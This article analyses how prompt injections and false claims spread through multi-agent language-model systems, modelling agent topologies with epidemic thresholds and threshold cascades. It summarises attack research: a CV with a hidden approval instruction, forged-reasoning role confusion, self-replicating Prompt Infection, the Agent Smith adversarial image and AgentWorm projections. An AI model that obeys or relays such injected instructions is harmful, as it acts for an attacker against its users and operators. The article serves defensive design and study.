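# Network topology and the spread of injected instructions through agent systems

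## Agent systems, injected instructions and communication graphs

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange text. One agent might search the web while another writes code and another checks the result. Because agents read what other agents wrote, a planted instruction or a mistake in one agent's input can reach agents that never saw the original source. How far it spreads depends partly on which agents read which. Engineers commonly arrange agents as a hub with workers around it, a hierarchy, a pipeline or an open group conversation. Several older theories of cascades, developed for diseases, fashions and overloaded infrastructure, offer predictions about which of these arrangements let planted instructions and mistakes spread.

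### One stream of text

An agent is a language model that reads text, calls tools and sends messages in pursuit of a task. The model alone only continues text. The rest comes from software around it, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe as tools, communication protocols and memory. Before each step this software assembles one long sequence out of the agent's standing instructions, the task, the conversation so far, whatever the tools returned and whatever other agents wrote. The model continues the sequence. If the continuation contains a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result. If it contains a message for another agent, the software copies the message into that agent's input. (Agents can also reach each other through shared files and memory, which wiring diagrams tend to leave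 out.)

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect injection, where the text arrives inside a document or a tool result. In direct injection, the attacker types the text in as the user. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) lists emails, webpages, tool responses and code repositories as possible carriers.

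Engineers solved a similar problem in older systems. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, until programmers adopted queries that stop the database from running a form field's contents as a command. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, and Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a 1980s redesign moved the signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer imitate them by whistling into the handset. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

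Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each stretch of input in tags that label it as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to give each label a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activations preserve those labels. They trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations, using identical text in every tag so that the classifier could not rely on wording. Then they put text that sounded like a user inside tool tags. In three of the models, the classifier still assigned a probability of 79 to 88 percent to "user". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. That result is a correlation, but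 a separate test with forged reasoning suggests that much of the attack's success depends on style. Rewording the forgery to keep its argument but remove its style cut success from 61 to 10 percent.

This is a particular problem for agent networks, because a supervisor's messages to its workers are real instructions, and a worker that followed no text from other agents would be useless.

Newer models resist injected instructions much better. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT‑Red, and trained GPT‑5.6 against it. The resulting model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT‑Red's direct injections, though attackers it wasn't trained against may succeed more often. For injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from over 95 percent on GPT‑5.1 to below 10 percent on GPT‑5.6 Sol, but an attacker who can try many times could still succeed.

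*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded through four entry points in a system that processed financial documents. The system had six agents, made up of an orchestrator, four specialists and an output agent. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time through user input, 43 percent through tool results, 31 percent through messages between agents, and 28 percent through the orchestrator's routing and aggregation. These rates run high because the experimenters reworked attacks that failed at first and reported the worst result among three models, all of them now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). The ordering is probably more useful than the rates. In the paper's opening example, a compliance agent reads a poisoned tool result and issues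 a tainted approval, which the orchestrator accepts and routes downstream without checking again.

### Who reads whom

A communication graph shows which agents read which others' output, with agents as nodes and message channels as edges. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of biased information in agent networks, uses a one-way edge where one agent receives another's responses. Two agents that read each other's output share a two-way edge. An agent's degree is the number of edges it has; a hub has many and a leaf has one. The direction of one-way edges matters as much as their number, because an agent that reads everyone's output but has no readers cannot pass anything on.

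The adjacency matrix represents the communication graph as a table of zeros and ones. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, set $a_{ij}=1$ when agent $i$ has agent $j$'s output in its context, and $a_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Row $i$ lists the agents that $i$ reads, and column $i$ lists the agents that read $i$. If every edge is two-way, the matrix is symmetric.

The point of writing it this way is that multiplication follows the messages. Let $x_j=1$ if agent $j$ is corrupted and 0 if not. Then

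$$(Ax)_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$$

counts the corrupted agents that agent $i$ reads. Repeating the multiplication traces exposure from one round to the next, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue (its spectral radius) sets the early growth rate that the epidemic threshold depends on.

### What the common frameworks actually build

Most developers get their graph from a framework, a software library that handles the message passing. Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, two for each of three graph shapes.

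They wired LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, in which one supervisor exchanges messages with every worker and the workers do not read each other's messages. LangGraph's original supervisor package is no longer actively maintained, and LangChain's *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor* tells developers to rebuild the same star with a main agent that calls its workers as tools. The developer chooses whether the main agent sees a worker's whole transcript or only its last message, so two systems with identical graphs can carry very different amounts of text along each edge. According to LangChain's *Multi-agent*, workers in this pattern start fresh on every call, so a corrupted worker would stay corrupted only if the main agent sent the bad content back to it. Putting a middle tier of agents between the supervisor and the workers turns the star into a tree.

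MetaGPT and LangChain served as the pipelines, or chains, with roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer working in order. CrewAI's *Processes* also describes a sequential mode, in which each output becomes context for the next task, alongside the hierarchical mode with a manager, so a framework's name is not enough to identify the topology. The word "chain" is not enough either, because the later roles in both of Xie and colleagues' pipelines read the accumulated output of earlier stages, not just the stage immediately before them. If every stage reads all the stages before it, a seven-stage pipeline has 21 one-way edges, one for every pair of agents, all running forward.

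In AutoGen and CAMEL, agents hold group conversations and all read a shared history. The communication graph is therefore a mesh, in which most or all agents read each other directly. AG2's *GroupChat*, which documents the AutoGen design, describes a manager that picks the next speaker and broadcasts each message to the other agents. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reports that Microsoft has since moved AutoGen to maintenance mode, and Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of its successor, Agent Framework, in April. Agent Framework's group chat is also a mesh in terms of who reads whom, because an orchestrator forwards every reply to every other agent before the next turn. Microsoft describes the internal layout as a star with the orchestrator in the middle, which is accurate for how messages are routed. The orchestrator need not be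 a language model. If it is a few lines of code that pick speakers in rotation, there is no model at the hub for an injected instruction to influence.

Some products offer both shapes. In Anthropic's Claude Code, subagents return results to the agent that called them, while members of an agent team message each other directly. Subagents that the main agent has named can also message each other, which adds edges between subagents to an otherwise star-shaped graph.

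### Seven agents, four shapes

A small example makes the comparison concrete. Take seven agents and connect them with two-way edges in four ways.

| Topology | Arrangement | Edges | Degree of each agent | Longest route between two agents |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Star | one hub, six leaves | 6 | hub 6, leaves 1 | 2 steps |
| Tree | one root, two managers, four workers | 6 | root 2, managers 3, workers 1 | 4 steps |
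| Chain | seven agents in a line | 6 | ends 1, the others 2 | 6 steps |
| Full mesh | every pair connected | 21 | 6 | 1 step |

With the hub as agent 1, the star's adjacency matrix is

$$A_{\text{star}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1&1&1&1\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Corrupting one leaf gives $Ax$ a single nonzero entry, for the hub, so the other five leaves see the injected content only if the hub adopts it. In the full mesh, corrupting any agent exposes the other six in the next round.

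The star, the tree and the chain have the same number of edges, so any difference between them comes from how those edges are arranged. The mesh has three and a half times as many edges, so comparing it with the others mixes the effect of shape with that of the number of messages. "Tree" here means the three-level hierarchy, although in mathematics the star and the chain are also trees because neither contains a loop. The best-connected agents in the tree are the managers, with three neighbours each, compared with two for the root.

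Two-way edges are a simplification. Xie and colleagues calibrated their model on five agents using a two-way star and a one-way chain, so the two networks differed in both direction and shape. In a one-way chain, corrupting the last agent doesn't affect the others. Making every edge two-way isolates the effect of shape, but it also lets content travel through the chain more freely than it would in most real pipelines.

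### Three things that can cascade

The graph shows where content could go, but whether it goes there depends on what is spreading.

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, a 2024 attack in which a compromised agent copies the malicious prompt and sends it to the agents connected to it. But obeying an instruction and copying it are separate events. In a group-chat test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent revealed a secret and the two others did not repeat it. This single case illustrates why an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker got the intended effect) is a poor stand-in for the transmission probability β, the chance that one corrupted message makes its reader adopt and repeat the content. If agents obeyed half of all injections and passed on a tenth of those they obeyed, the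 attack success rate would be 50 percent and β would be 5 percent. The natural model is single-contact contagion, as for a disease, in which each corrupted message has its own chance of spreading the instruction and one can be enough.

*An error that an agent believes.* "Believes" is shorthand for adopting a false claim, which Xie and colleagues count an agent as having done when its output entails the claim or depends on it. For example, if an early message names the wrong version of a software library, an engineer agent that writes code for that version has adopted the error even if it never mentions the version. A reviewer agent that quotes the claim in order to reject it has not. Such errors can spread without an attacker, because of what Reid and colleagues call conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them independently. The calibration runs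 in *From Spark to Fire*, however, tracked a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected when the codeword appeared in its output. This measures copying cleanly, but the resulting β may not hold for claims that an agent could check.

An agent that can compare its sources may adopt content only once enough of them agree, which requires a threshold model. The adoption threshold φ is the fraction of an agent's sources that must be corrupted before it adopts the content. This model changes how topology affects spread. One corrupted neighbour is half the sources of an agent in the middle of the seven-agent chain, but only a sixth of the sources of an agent in the full mesh. With φ at one third, the chain agent adopts the content and the mesh agent does not, even though a single-contact infection reaches every agent soonest in the mesh.

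*A failure that shifts work to others.* An agent can crash, stall or run out of budget without sending false information to anyone. In the seven-agent tree, suppose one manager stops and the root gives its two workers to the other manager, which now supervises four. If that load exceeds its capacity, it fails too, and the root has no managers left. Models of load redistribution track work rather than messages, so they need each agent's load and capacity, which a communication graph does not contain. Where one agent cannot run without another, the two have a dependency link, even if they never exchange a message, and the right tool is a model of interdependent networks.

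Several agents can also go wrong together without a cascade. Reid and colleagues call one version of this "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. In the group-chat tests of *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work on others too. If all seven agents open the same poisoned webpage, all seven may obey it without passing the instruction to one another. An experiment on topology has to rule this out. *Corrupting Ties* plants the bias in the responses of chosen agents only, runs every network once with the injection and once without, and compares the other agents between the two runs.

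## Spread by a single message and the epidemic threshold

In single-contact contagion, each message from a corrupted agent has its own chance β of corrupting the reader, whatever the reader's other sources wrote. Each round, a corrupted agent drops the injected content with chance δ, after which it can be corrupted again. Epidemiologists call this an SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible). In this model, β, δ and the communication graph determine whether a small infection dies out or grows, and the boundary between these outcomes is the epidemic threshold.

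### From one message to a growth condition

Let $s_j(t)$ be the probability that agent $j$ is corrupted in round $t$. A message from $j$ corrupts its reader $i$ with probability $\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$ and fails to do so with probability $1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$. If the messages act independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

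$$f_i(t)=1-\prod_j\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr).$$

With β = 0.3 and two sources that are certainly corrupted, this gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Adding the two chances would give 0.6, which double-counts the cases where both messages succeed.

An agent is corrupted in the next round if it was corrupted and kept the content, or if it was clean and caught it:

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)f_i(t).$$

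Xie and colleagues use this form for agents. It tracks probabilities and treats agents' states as independent. That is an approximation, since a supervisor can corrupt its workers, which makes their states correlated.

Now suppose the infection has only just started and every $s$ is around 0.01. Multiplying out the product gives 1, minus β times the sum of the corrupted sources, plus terms that multiply two or more of the $s$ together. Those terms are around 0.0001 or less, so drop them, and treat $1-s_i$ as 1. In matrix form, what remains is

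$$\mathbf{s}(t+1)\approx\bigl((1-\delta)I+\beta A\bigr)\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Each round multiplies the infection by the same matrix. If $\mathbf{s}$ happens to be the pattern that $A$ stretches most, so that $A\mathbf{s}=\rho\mathbf{s}$, then one round multiplies it by $1-\delta+\beta\rho$. In a connected two-way graph every starting point contains some of that pattern, and after enough rounds it dominates. The infection grows if the factor exceeds 1, which means

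$$\beta\rho(A)>\delta,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\beta}{\delta}>\frac{1}{\rho(A)}.$$

Both simplifications overstate the spread. So when the simplified infection shrinks to nothing, the full equations shrink to nothing too.

Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues derived this threshold for computer viruses in 2003. The journal version is *Epidemic thresholds in real networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008). Their update rule, restated in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026), differs slightly from the one above because it lets a node recover and catch the virus again in the same step. The difference is a product of two small numbers, so it disappears in the linear version and the threshold is the same. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) extended the eigenvalue condition to a wide range of virus models, including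 all those in the standard literature.

### The seven agents again

The star's spectral radius, ρ, follows from counting routes. A corrupted leaf can reach only the hub, which can then reach six leaves, so the number of routes grows sixfold every two rounds, or by a factor of √6 ≈ 2.45 per round. In the full mesh, every agent has six readers each round, so ρ is 6. For the chain, ρ is $2\cos(\pi/8) \approx 1.85$, and for the tree it is exactly 2. The last column below shows the growth factor for agents that drop the content 20 percent of the time and adopt it from 5 percent of corrupted messages.

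| Topology | ρ | Critical β/δ | Growth per round at β = 0.05, δ = 0.2 |
| - | - | - | - |
| Chain | 1.85 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Tree | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Star | 2.45 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Full mesh | 6.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |

With these rates the mesh amplifies a small infection and the other three graphs suppress it. Those three sparse graphs differ so little that a modest error in the estimate of β or δ would outweigh the differences. Differences between topologies widen as systems grow, because a chain's ρ never exceeds 2, while a star's is $\sqrt{n-1}$ and a mesh's is $n-1$. With 50 agents, ρ is 7 for the star and 49 for the mesh.

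One densely connected group can be enough to lower the epidemic threshold of the whole system. Hoang and Nguyen prove that the threshold of a two-way network is never higher than that of any community within it. A hierarchy of thirty agents that contains one four-agent group chat therefore has a ρ of at least 3, however sparse the rest of it is. They also simulated an infection in a contact network of 369 residents of an English town. The infection was strong enough to sustain itself in only some communities, but it persisted in all of them because those communities kept reinfecting the rest.

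The calculation so far gives every agent the same δ, which real systems seldom do. Workers that start fresh on every call have δ close to 1, while a supervisor that keeps its whole transcript may have δ close to 0. For a seven-agent star with separate recovery rates, the same algebra gives growth when

$$6\beta^2>\delta_{\text{hub}}\,\delta_{\text{leaf}}.$$

If the workers forget everything after each call and β is 0.2, the hub must have at least a 24 percent chance of dropping the content each round to stop the growth. A hub that never forgets keeps the network above the threshold for any β, so clearing the workers' memory doesn't help much unless something also clears the hub's.

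In large networks, extreme hubs can remove the threshold. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied networks in which the share of nodes with $k$ links falls off as a power of $k$, roughly as on the early internet. Most nodes have few links, a few have very many, and the average of $k^2$ increases without limit as the network grows. In their simulations of up to 8.5 million nodes, infections persisted at every spreading rate they tried. Their companion paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, found that the ordinary threshold returns when very large hubs are rare enough. In *Epidemic spreading in correlated complex networks* (2002), Boguñá and Pastor-Satorras found a threshold inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of the connections between nodes of different degree. The threshold of a star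 also shrinks as the star grows. Its critical β/δ is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven agents and 0.01 for 10,001.

Even when the epidemic threshold vanishes, a persistent infection can be confined to a small share of the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula for the infected share is $2e^{-1/(m\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate and $m$ is half the average number of links. With six links on average and $\lambda$ at 0.05, the infection never dies out, but it infects only about 0.25% of the network. They thought this explained why real computer viruses lingered at very low levels for months after antivirus updates had appeared. An agent framework with a handful of workers is far too small for the threshold to vanish.

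### A pipeline has a spectral radius of zero

One-way graphs are a hard case for the criterion. If each agent in the seven-agent chain reads only the one before it, multiplying a vector by $A$ moves every entry one place down the chain, so seven multiplications leave only zeros. The spectral radius ρ is therefore 0, so βρ is 0 for every β, and by the criterion no injection can grow.

Yet if each stage runs once and β is 0.9, an instruction planted in the first agent reaches the last with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53. This is consistent with the epidemic threshold because the spectral radius describes spread over many rounds, and content can keep multiplying that long only if it can return to agents it has already left. A pipeline has no loops, so the content passes through once and dies out. By then, however, the pipeline has delivered its output, and somebody may already have acted on it.

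For a small system with one-way edges, the more useful question is therefore reachability: whether a directed path leads from where the content enters to the agent whose output matters. Without such a path, the content cannot reach that agent, whatever the value of β. If there is a single path of k hops, the content arrives with probability β^k.

Extra forward edges change that probability a great deal without changing ρ at all. If every stage reads all the earlier stages, as the later roles in common pipelines do, the matrix still has no loops and ρ is still 0. With β at 0.5, an injection at the first of seven stages reaches the last with probability 0.016 when each stage reads only its predecessor. When each stage reads everything before it, working through the product rule stage by stage gives 0.95. (That treats every extra copy of the content as a fresh, independent chance to corrupt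 the reader, which is generous to the attacker.)

A backward edge can make the criterion overstate the risk. If a reviewer can send work back to the engineer, for example, that single edge creates a loop and raises ρ from 0 to 1. The criterion for growth, which could never be met before, is now met whenever β exceeds δ. But the actual risk hardly changes if the loop runs only once or twice before the job ends.

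### What Xie and colleagues fitted

Xie and colleagues' own calibration includes this hard case. Their "layered" topology is a one-way chain of five agents, so its ρ is 0. They fitted a β of 0.92 and a δ of 0.005 for it, so the growth condition becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false. The codeword they tracked still reached 92 percent coverage, the average share of agents that had reproduced it by the end.

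They ran each topology 20 times for five rounds. These are the fitted values under the product rule, with the spectral radii worked out from the edges they list:

| Five-agent topology | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ | Final coverage |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Star, two-way | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Chain, one-way | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random reverse edges | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |
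| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The chain with reverse edges fits the criterion even less well. Xie and colleagues gave each neighbouring pair a 30 percent chance of a reverse edge and drew the edges once, so the graph had a 76 percent chance of containing at least one. Any reverse edge raises ρ to 1 or more, yet coverage was lower than in the pure chain. They describe their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor, and on this evidence that is about right. The star and the mesh easily meet the condition, but with δ this close to zero, so would almost any graph that contains a loop. A threshold can separate safe designs from dangerous ones only if agents recover at a meaningful rate, and they hardly recovered in these runs.

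The fitted curves follow the data closely, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points for the star and the chain. This supports the model less than the small error suggests, because each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points. The model also starts all five agents with the same probability of being corrupted, equal to the average coverage after the first round, rather than starting with one corrupted agent and four clean ones. In the chain, this gives the agent at the far end some chance of holding the codeword before the model simulates any spread. The fits therefore test whether the equation can produce a curve of the right shape, but they are a much weaker test of whether it correctly predicts the codeword's route through the network.

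The fits do show that the same model and message can have a different β in different topologies. The codeword had no meaning, and the agents' job was the same in each topology, yet β ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. One plausible reason is that an agent in the mesh may see the same codeword four times in a round. If it ignores one copy, it will probably ignore the others too, so four copies have less effect than four independent tries, which lowers the fitted β. A longer context might also make any one item easier to overlook. Either way, a designer who measured β on a chain and used it for the mesh would overestimate the speed of the spread.

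Xie and colleagues also tried an exponential infection rule, $1-\exp(-\beta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j)$. On the chain, its squared error was about twenty times that of the product rule, with β at its upper limit of 1. The rule fit poorly because, with a single corrupted source, it can't produce an adoption chance above $1-e^{-1}$, or 63 percent, and the chain's agents copied the codeword more often than that.

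They then fitted the product rule to logs of actual attacks that embedded a malicious claim in a task. The average squared error was 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. The fitted β varied widely between frameworks with the same nominal shape. Among the stars, it was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, and among the pipelines, it was 0.59 for MetaGPT and 0.985 for LangChain. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between topologies.

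*Contagion Networks* (2026) instead builds the matrix from measured influence. It studies how one agent's preferences as an evaluator spread to other agents, and models influence along a chain as the product of the influences at each hop, as in the pipeline calculation above. The spectral radius is about 1.002 for a chain of identical models and 1.402 for a fully connected group. The matrix sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, which amounts to assuming δ = 0, so any loop of positive influence pushes the value above 1. The excess over 1 measures how strongly agents feed back into each other. It is 0.402 for the fully connected group but only 0.002 for the chain, which has almost no feedback.

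### Full coverage in five of six frameworks

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues used a tracer that agents could act on, unlike the codeword. It was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent that receives incoming work and tracked it through six frameworks. They counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it.

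In MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2 percent of agents had adopted it, with large differences between runs. Several of these systems had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this didn't stop the notice from spreading.

Nearly all the systems reached 100 percent coverage, so final coverage can't rank the topologies, but they can still be compared by how coverage grew over time. In the pipelines, it rose one stage at a time. In the stars, it jumped once the supervisor had adopted the notice, and LangGraph reached high coverage by the second message. The group chats were fully contaminated by the third message. Each had only three agents, so the agents must have adopted the notice in roughly their first message.

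The experiment shows that small systems can saturate under conditions that favour saturation. The systems had only three or four agents, and standing instructions carry more authority than a stray sentence on a webpage. Entry position also matters. In the same two stars, content that Xie and colleagues planted in a worker spread far less than content planted in the supervisor. The experiment also shows that dividing labour among roles is not enough by itself to catch a bad premise. A reviewer who receives the premise as part of the brief has no particular reason to question it.

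### More edges or more influence?

Every comparison so far assumes that adding an edge adds a full extra chance of infection. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show that whether density affects the threshold depends on this assumption. In their model, an agent that receives a false claim either adopts or rejects it, and an agent that has adopted it can later correct itself. If each edge carries a fixed amount of exposure, the growth condition again depends on ρ(A), so density matters. If each sender instead divides a fixed total influence $b$ equally among its readers, every column of the influence matrix sums to $b$. The matrix's spectral radius is then $b$ for any graph, so a mesh has the same threshold as a star.

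Which assumption fits agents depends on how they communicate. A group chat broadcast suggests fixed exposure per edge, because every reader gets the complete text without reducing what the others get. A supervisor that writes separate short instructions under a token limit is closer to the fixed budget. Xie and colleagues' estimates fall between the two, with a fitted β of 0.92 for the chain and 0.37 for the mesh. The mesh's β would have been 0.23 if the chain's value had simply been divided among four readers, and 0.92 if there had been no dilution.

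Niu and colleagues tested the per-edge case with six copies of grok-4.3, arranged in a ring, in a graph where each agent had four neighbours, and in a full mesh. The agents answered 36 fictional two-option questions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and each neighbour's report had a stated reliability of 0.80. One agent started with the false answer and converted an average of 0.67 neighbours in the ring, 1.33 in the four-neighbour graph and 1.67 in the full mesh. The share of exposed neighbours who converted was one third in all three arrangements.

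That regularity comes from the design. The model followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six agents had a private source with reliability below 0.80. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of exposure, showing that conversions rise in proportion to the number of readers when susceptibility is held fixed. It doesn't measure how gullible grok-4.3 is.

On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the false answer spread until it stopped. It reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both denser graphs. The maximum was 33 percent, because by then every agent with a weak source had adopted the false answer. In the ring, some of these agents did not adopt it because a neighbour with a stronger source sat between them and the false answer and did not pass it on. A few resistant agents can block a route in a sparse graph, but in a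 full mesh there is always another route.

Their simulations also show how blurry the threshold is in a small system, where chance can take a single run far from the average that the equations describe. They ran 21,000 random trajectories on 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven had adopted the claim. In the runs with a fixed exposure per edge, outbreaks happened 4.6 percent of the time even at a growth ratio of 0.64, below the threshold of 1. They happened 19.6 percent of the time at a ratio of 1.2 and 58.4 percent at 2.4, so the claim often failed to spread widely even well above the threshold.

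### Exponential spread under random pairing

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of exponential spread among agents. It simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads both images and text. The agents had no fixed topology and paired off at random in each round. One member of each pair showed the other an image from its memory and asked a question. The agent that answered then stored the image in its own memory and could show it to other agents in later rounds. The attackers altered one image so that agents tended to retrieve it and both members of the pair tended to produce a chosen harmful sentence.

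Only the questioner can infect, and only half the agents ask questions in a given round. Writing $c$ for the share of agents that carry the image, and δ for the recovery rate,

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\delta c.$$

The image spreads if β > 2δ, and the share of agents carrying it settles at $1-2\delta/\beta$. This is the familiar condition βρ > δ, where ρ = ½ is the average number of agents each agent reads from per round. Starting from a single carrier, the number of rounds the image needs to spread through the population grows with the logarithm of the population's size. With β = 1 and δ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

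In the million-agent run, nearly all the agents were producing the harmful output after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started that run with the image in 1,024 agents' memories. By their formula, starting from a single agent would have added only about 14 rounds. The runs with 256 agents did start from a single agent. In one setting with short, repetitive conversations, 23 percent of the agents had produced the output at least once by round 8, 94 percent by round 16 and almost all by round 24.

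Recovery worked as the model predicts. An agent recovers when newer images push the bad one out of its memory, so a smaller memory means a higher δ. In one comparison, cutting the memory from ten images to two reduced the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78 to 54 percent. This slowed the spread but didn't stop it. In a few failed attacks, agents kept spreading the image after they stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, the reverse of obeying an injection without repeating it.

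How far this applies to prompt injection is less clear. Gu and colleagues ran the same simulation with a text instruction designed to spread and with instructions written into an image, and neither infected a single agent. Infection grew exponentially only when the image was optimised against the model the agents ran on. The contact pattern makes no difference if β is zero. When β is near one, random pairing is about as favourable to an attacker as any pattern can be, because carriers keep meeting uninfected agents until few are left.

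More recently, *AgentWorm* (2026) applied the same reasoning to text-based agents in actual use. It considers 40,000 agents running the OpenClaw software, assumes that each one contacts five others per cycle, and uses measured attack success rates as the chance of infection. These rates were 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5, so a corrupted agent would initially infect 2.0 others per cycle with Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 with Minimax-M2.5. For Minimax-M2.5, the paper projects that infection would come close to its maximum within seven or eight cycles. Both models would stay above the epidemic threshold even if operators cleaned up half of the infected agents every cycle.

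The curves extrapolate from measured success rates; no such epidemic took place. They also leave out topology, because logistic growth assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The numbers hold only if every successful attack also makes the agent pass it on. If only a tenth did, 4.2 would fall to 0.42. The infection would then persist at the projection's baseline, in which operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, but would die out if they cleaned half.

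## Agents that weigh several messages before adopting one

When an agent has to settle a disputed point, messages from clean neighbours may count against a corrupted message. Threshold models describe such agents, and they largely reverse the epidemic threshold's ranking of topologies.

### The threshold rule

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, considered agents that choose between two states by looking at their neighbours. An agent $i$ with $k_i$ sources, of which $m_i$ are corrupted, adopts the content when

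$$\frac{m_i}{k_i}\ge\varphi,$$

and it never drops it again. Watts used a fraction rather than a count because each signal matters less to an agent that receives many. One corrupted neighbour makes up 1/k of what an agent hears, so it can tip the agent only if φ ≤ 1/k. Watts called such agents vulnerable and all others stable. Each extra edge to a clean agent raises k, and enough of them turn a vulnerable agent into a stable one. This is how additional edges can protect a network.

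Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguished simple contagions, which need one source, from complex contagions, which need at least two. In a simple contagion, repeated exposures add to the risk even if they all come from the same carrier. In a complex contagion, one agent could repeat a message ten times without effect, but the same message from a second agent might be enough. One reason they give for needing more than one source is credibility, since a story is less likely to be invented if several people tell it. That reasoning is less reliable for language-model agents, because two of them may have copied the claim from the same poisoned page.

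### One corrupted agent among seven

In the earlier seven-agent graphs, with two-way edges, φ = 0.3 and one corrupted agent, agents with up to three neighbours are now vulnerable, and agents with four or more are stable.

| Topology | Outcome at φ = 0.3 | Highest φ at which all seven adopt |
| - | - | - |
| Chain, any start | all seven adopt | 0.50 |
| Tree, any start | all seven adopt | 0.33 |
| Star, leaf corrupted | no spread | 0.17 |
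| Star, hub corrupted | all seven adopt | 1.00 |
| Full mesh, any start | no spread | 0.17 |

In the tree, a corrupted worker is one of its manager's three neighbours, or 33 percent, so the manager adopts the content. The manager's other worker receives messages only from the manager, so it adopts the content too. The manager is also one of the root's two neighbours, so the root adopts the content, followed by the second manager and then that manager's workers. In the mesh, a corrupted agent is only one of every other agent's six neighbours, so no other agent adopts the content. The star's hub also has six neighbours and does not adopt content from a single corrupted leaf, but each leaf receives messages only from the hub, so if the hub is corrupted, all the leaves adopt the content in one round.

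The epidemic threshold put the mesh at the greatest risk, followed by the star, the tree and the chain. When agents weigh several messages before adopting one, the mesh is the safest and the chain and tree are the most vulnerable. This result depends on φ, because when φ is below one sixth, an injected instruction spreads through all four graphs no matter where it starts.

The mesh also loses its protection when a second agent is corrupted. The share rises from 1/6 to 2/6, and the other five agents all adopt the content in the next round.

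Watts found the same brittleness in large random networks. Suppose a share $p_k$ of agents have $k$ neighbours and the average is $z$. Following an edge leads to an agent with $k$ neighbours with probability $kp_k/z$. If that agent is vulnerable, it can pass the content on to $k-1$ others. A single corrupted agent can therefore set off a large cascade when

$$\frac{1}{z}\sum_{k\le 1/\varphi}k(k-1)p_k>1.$$

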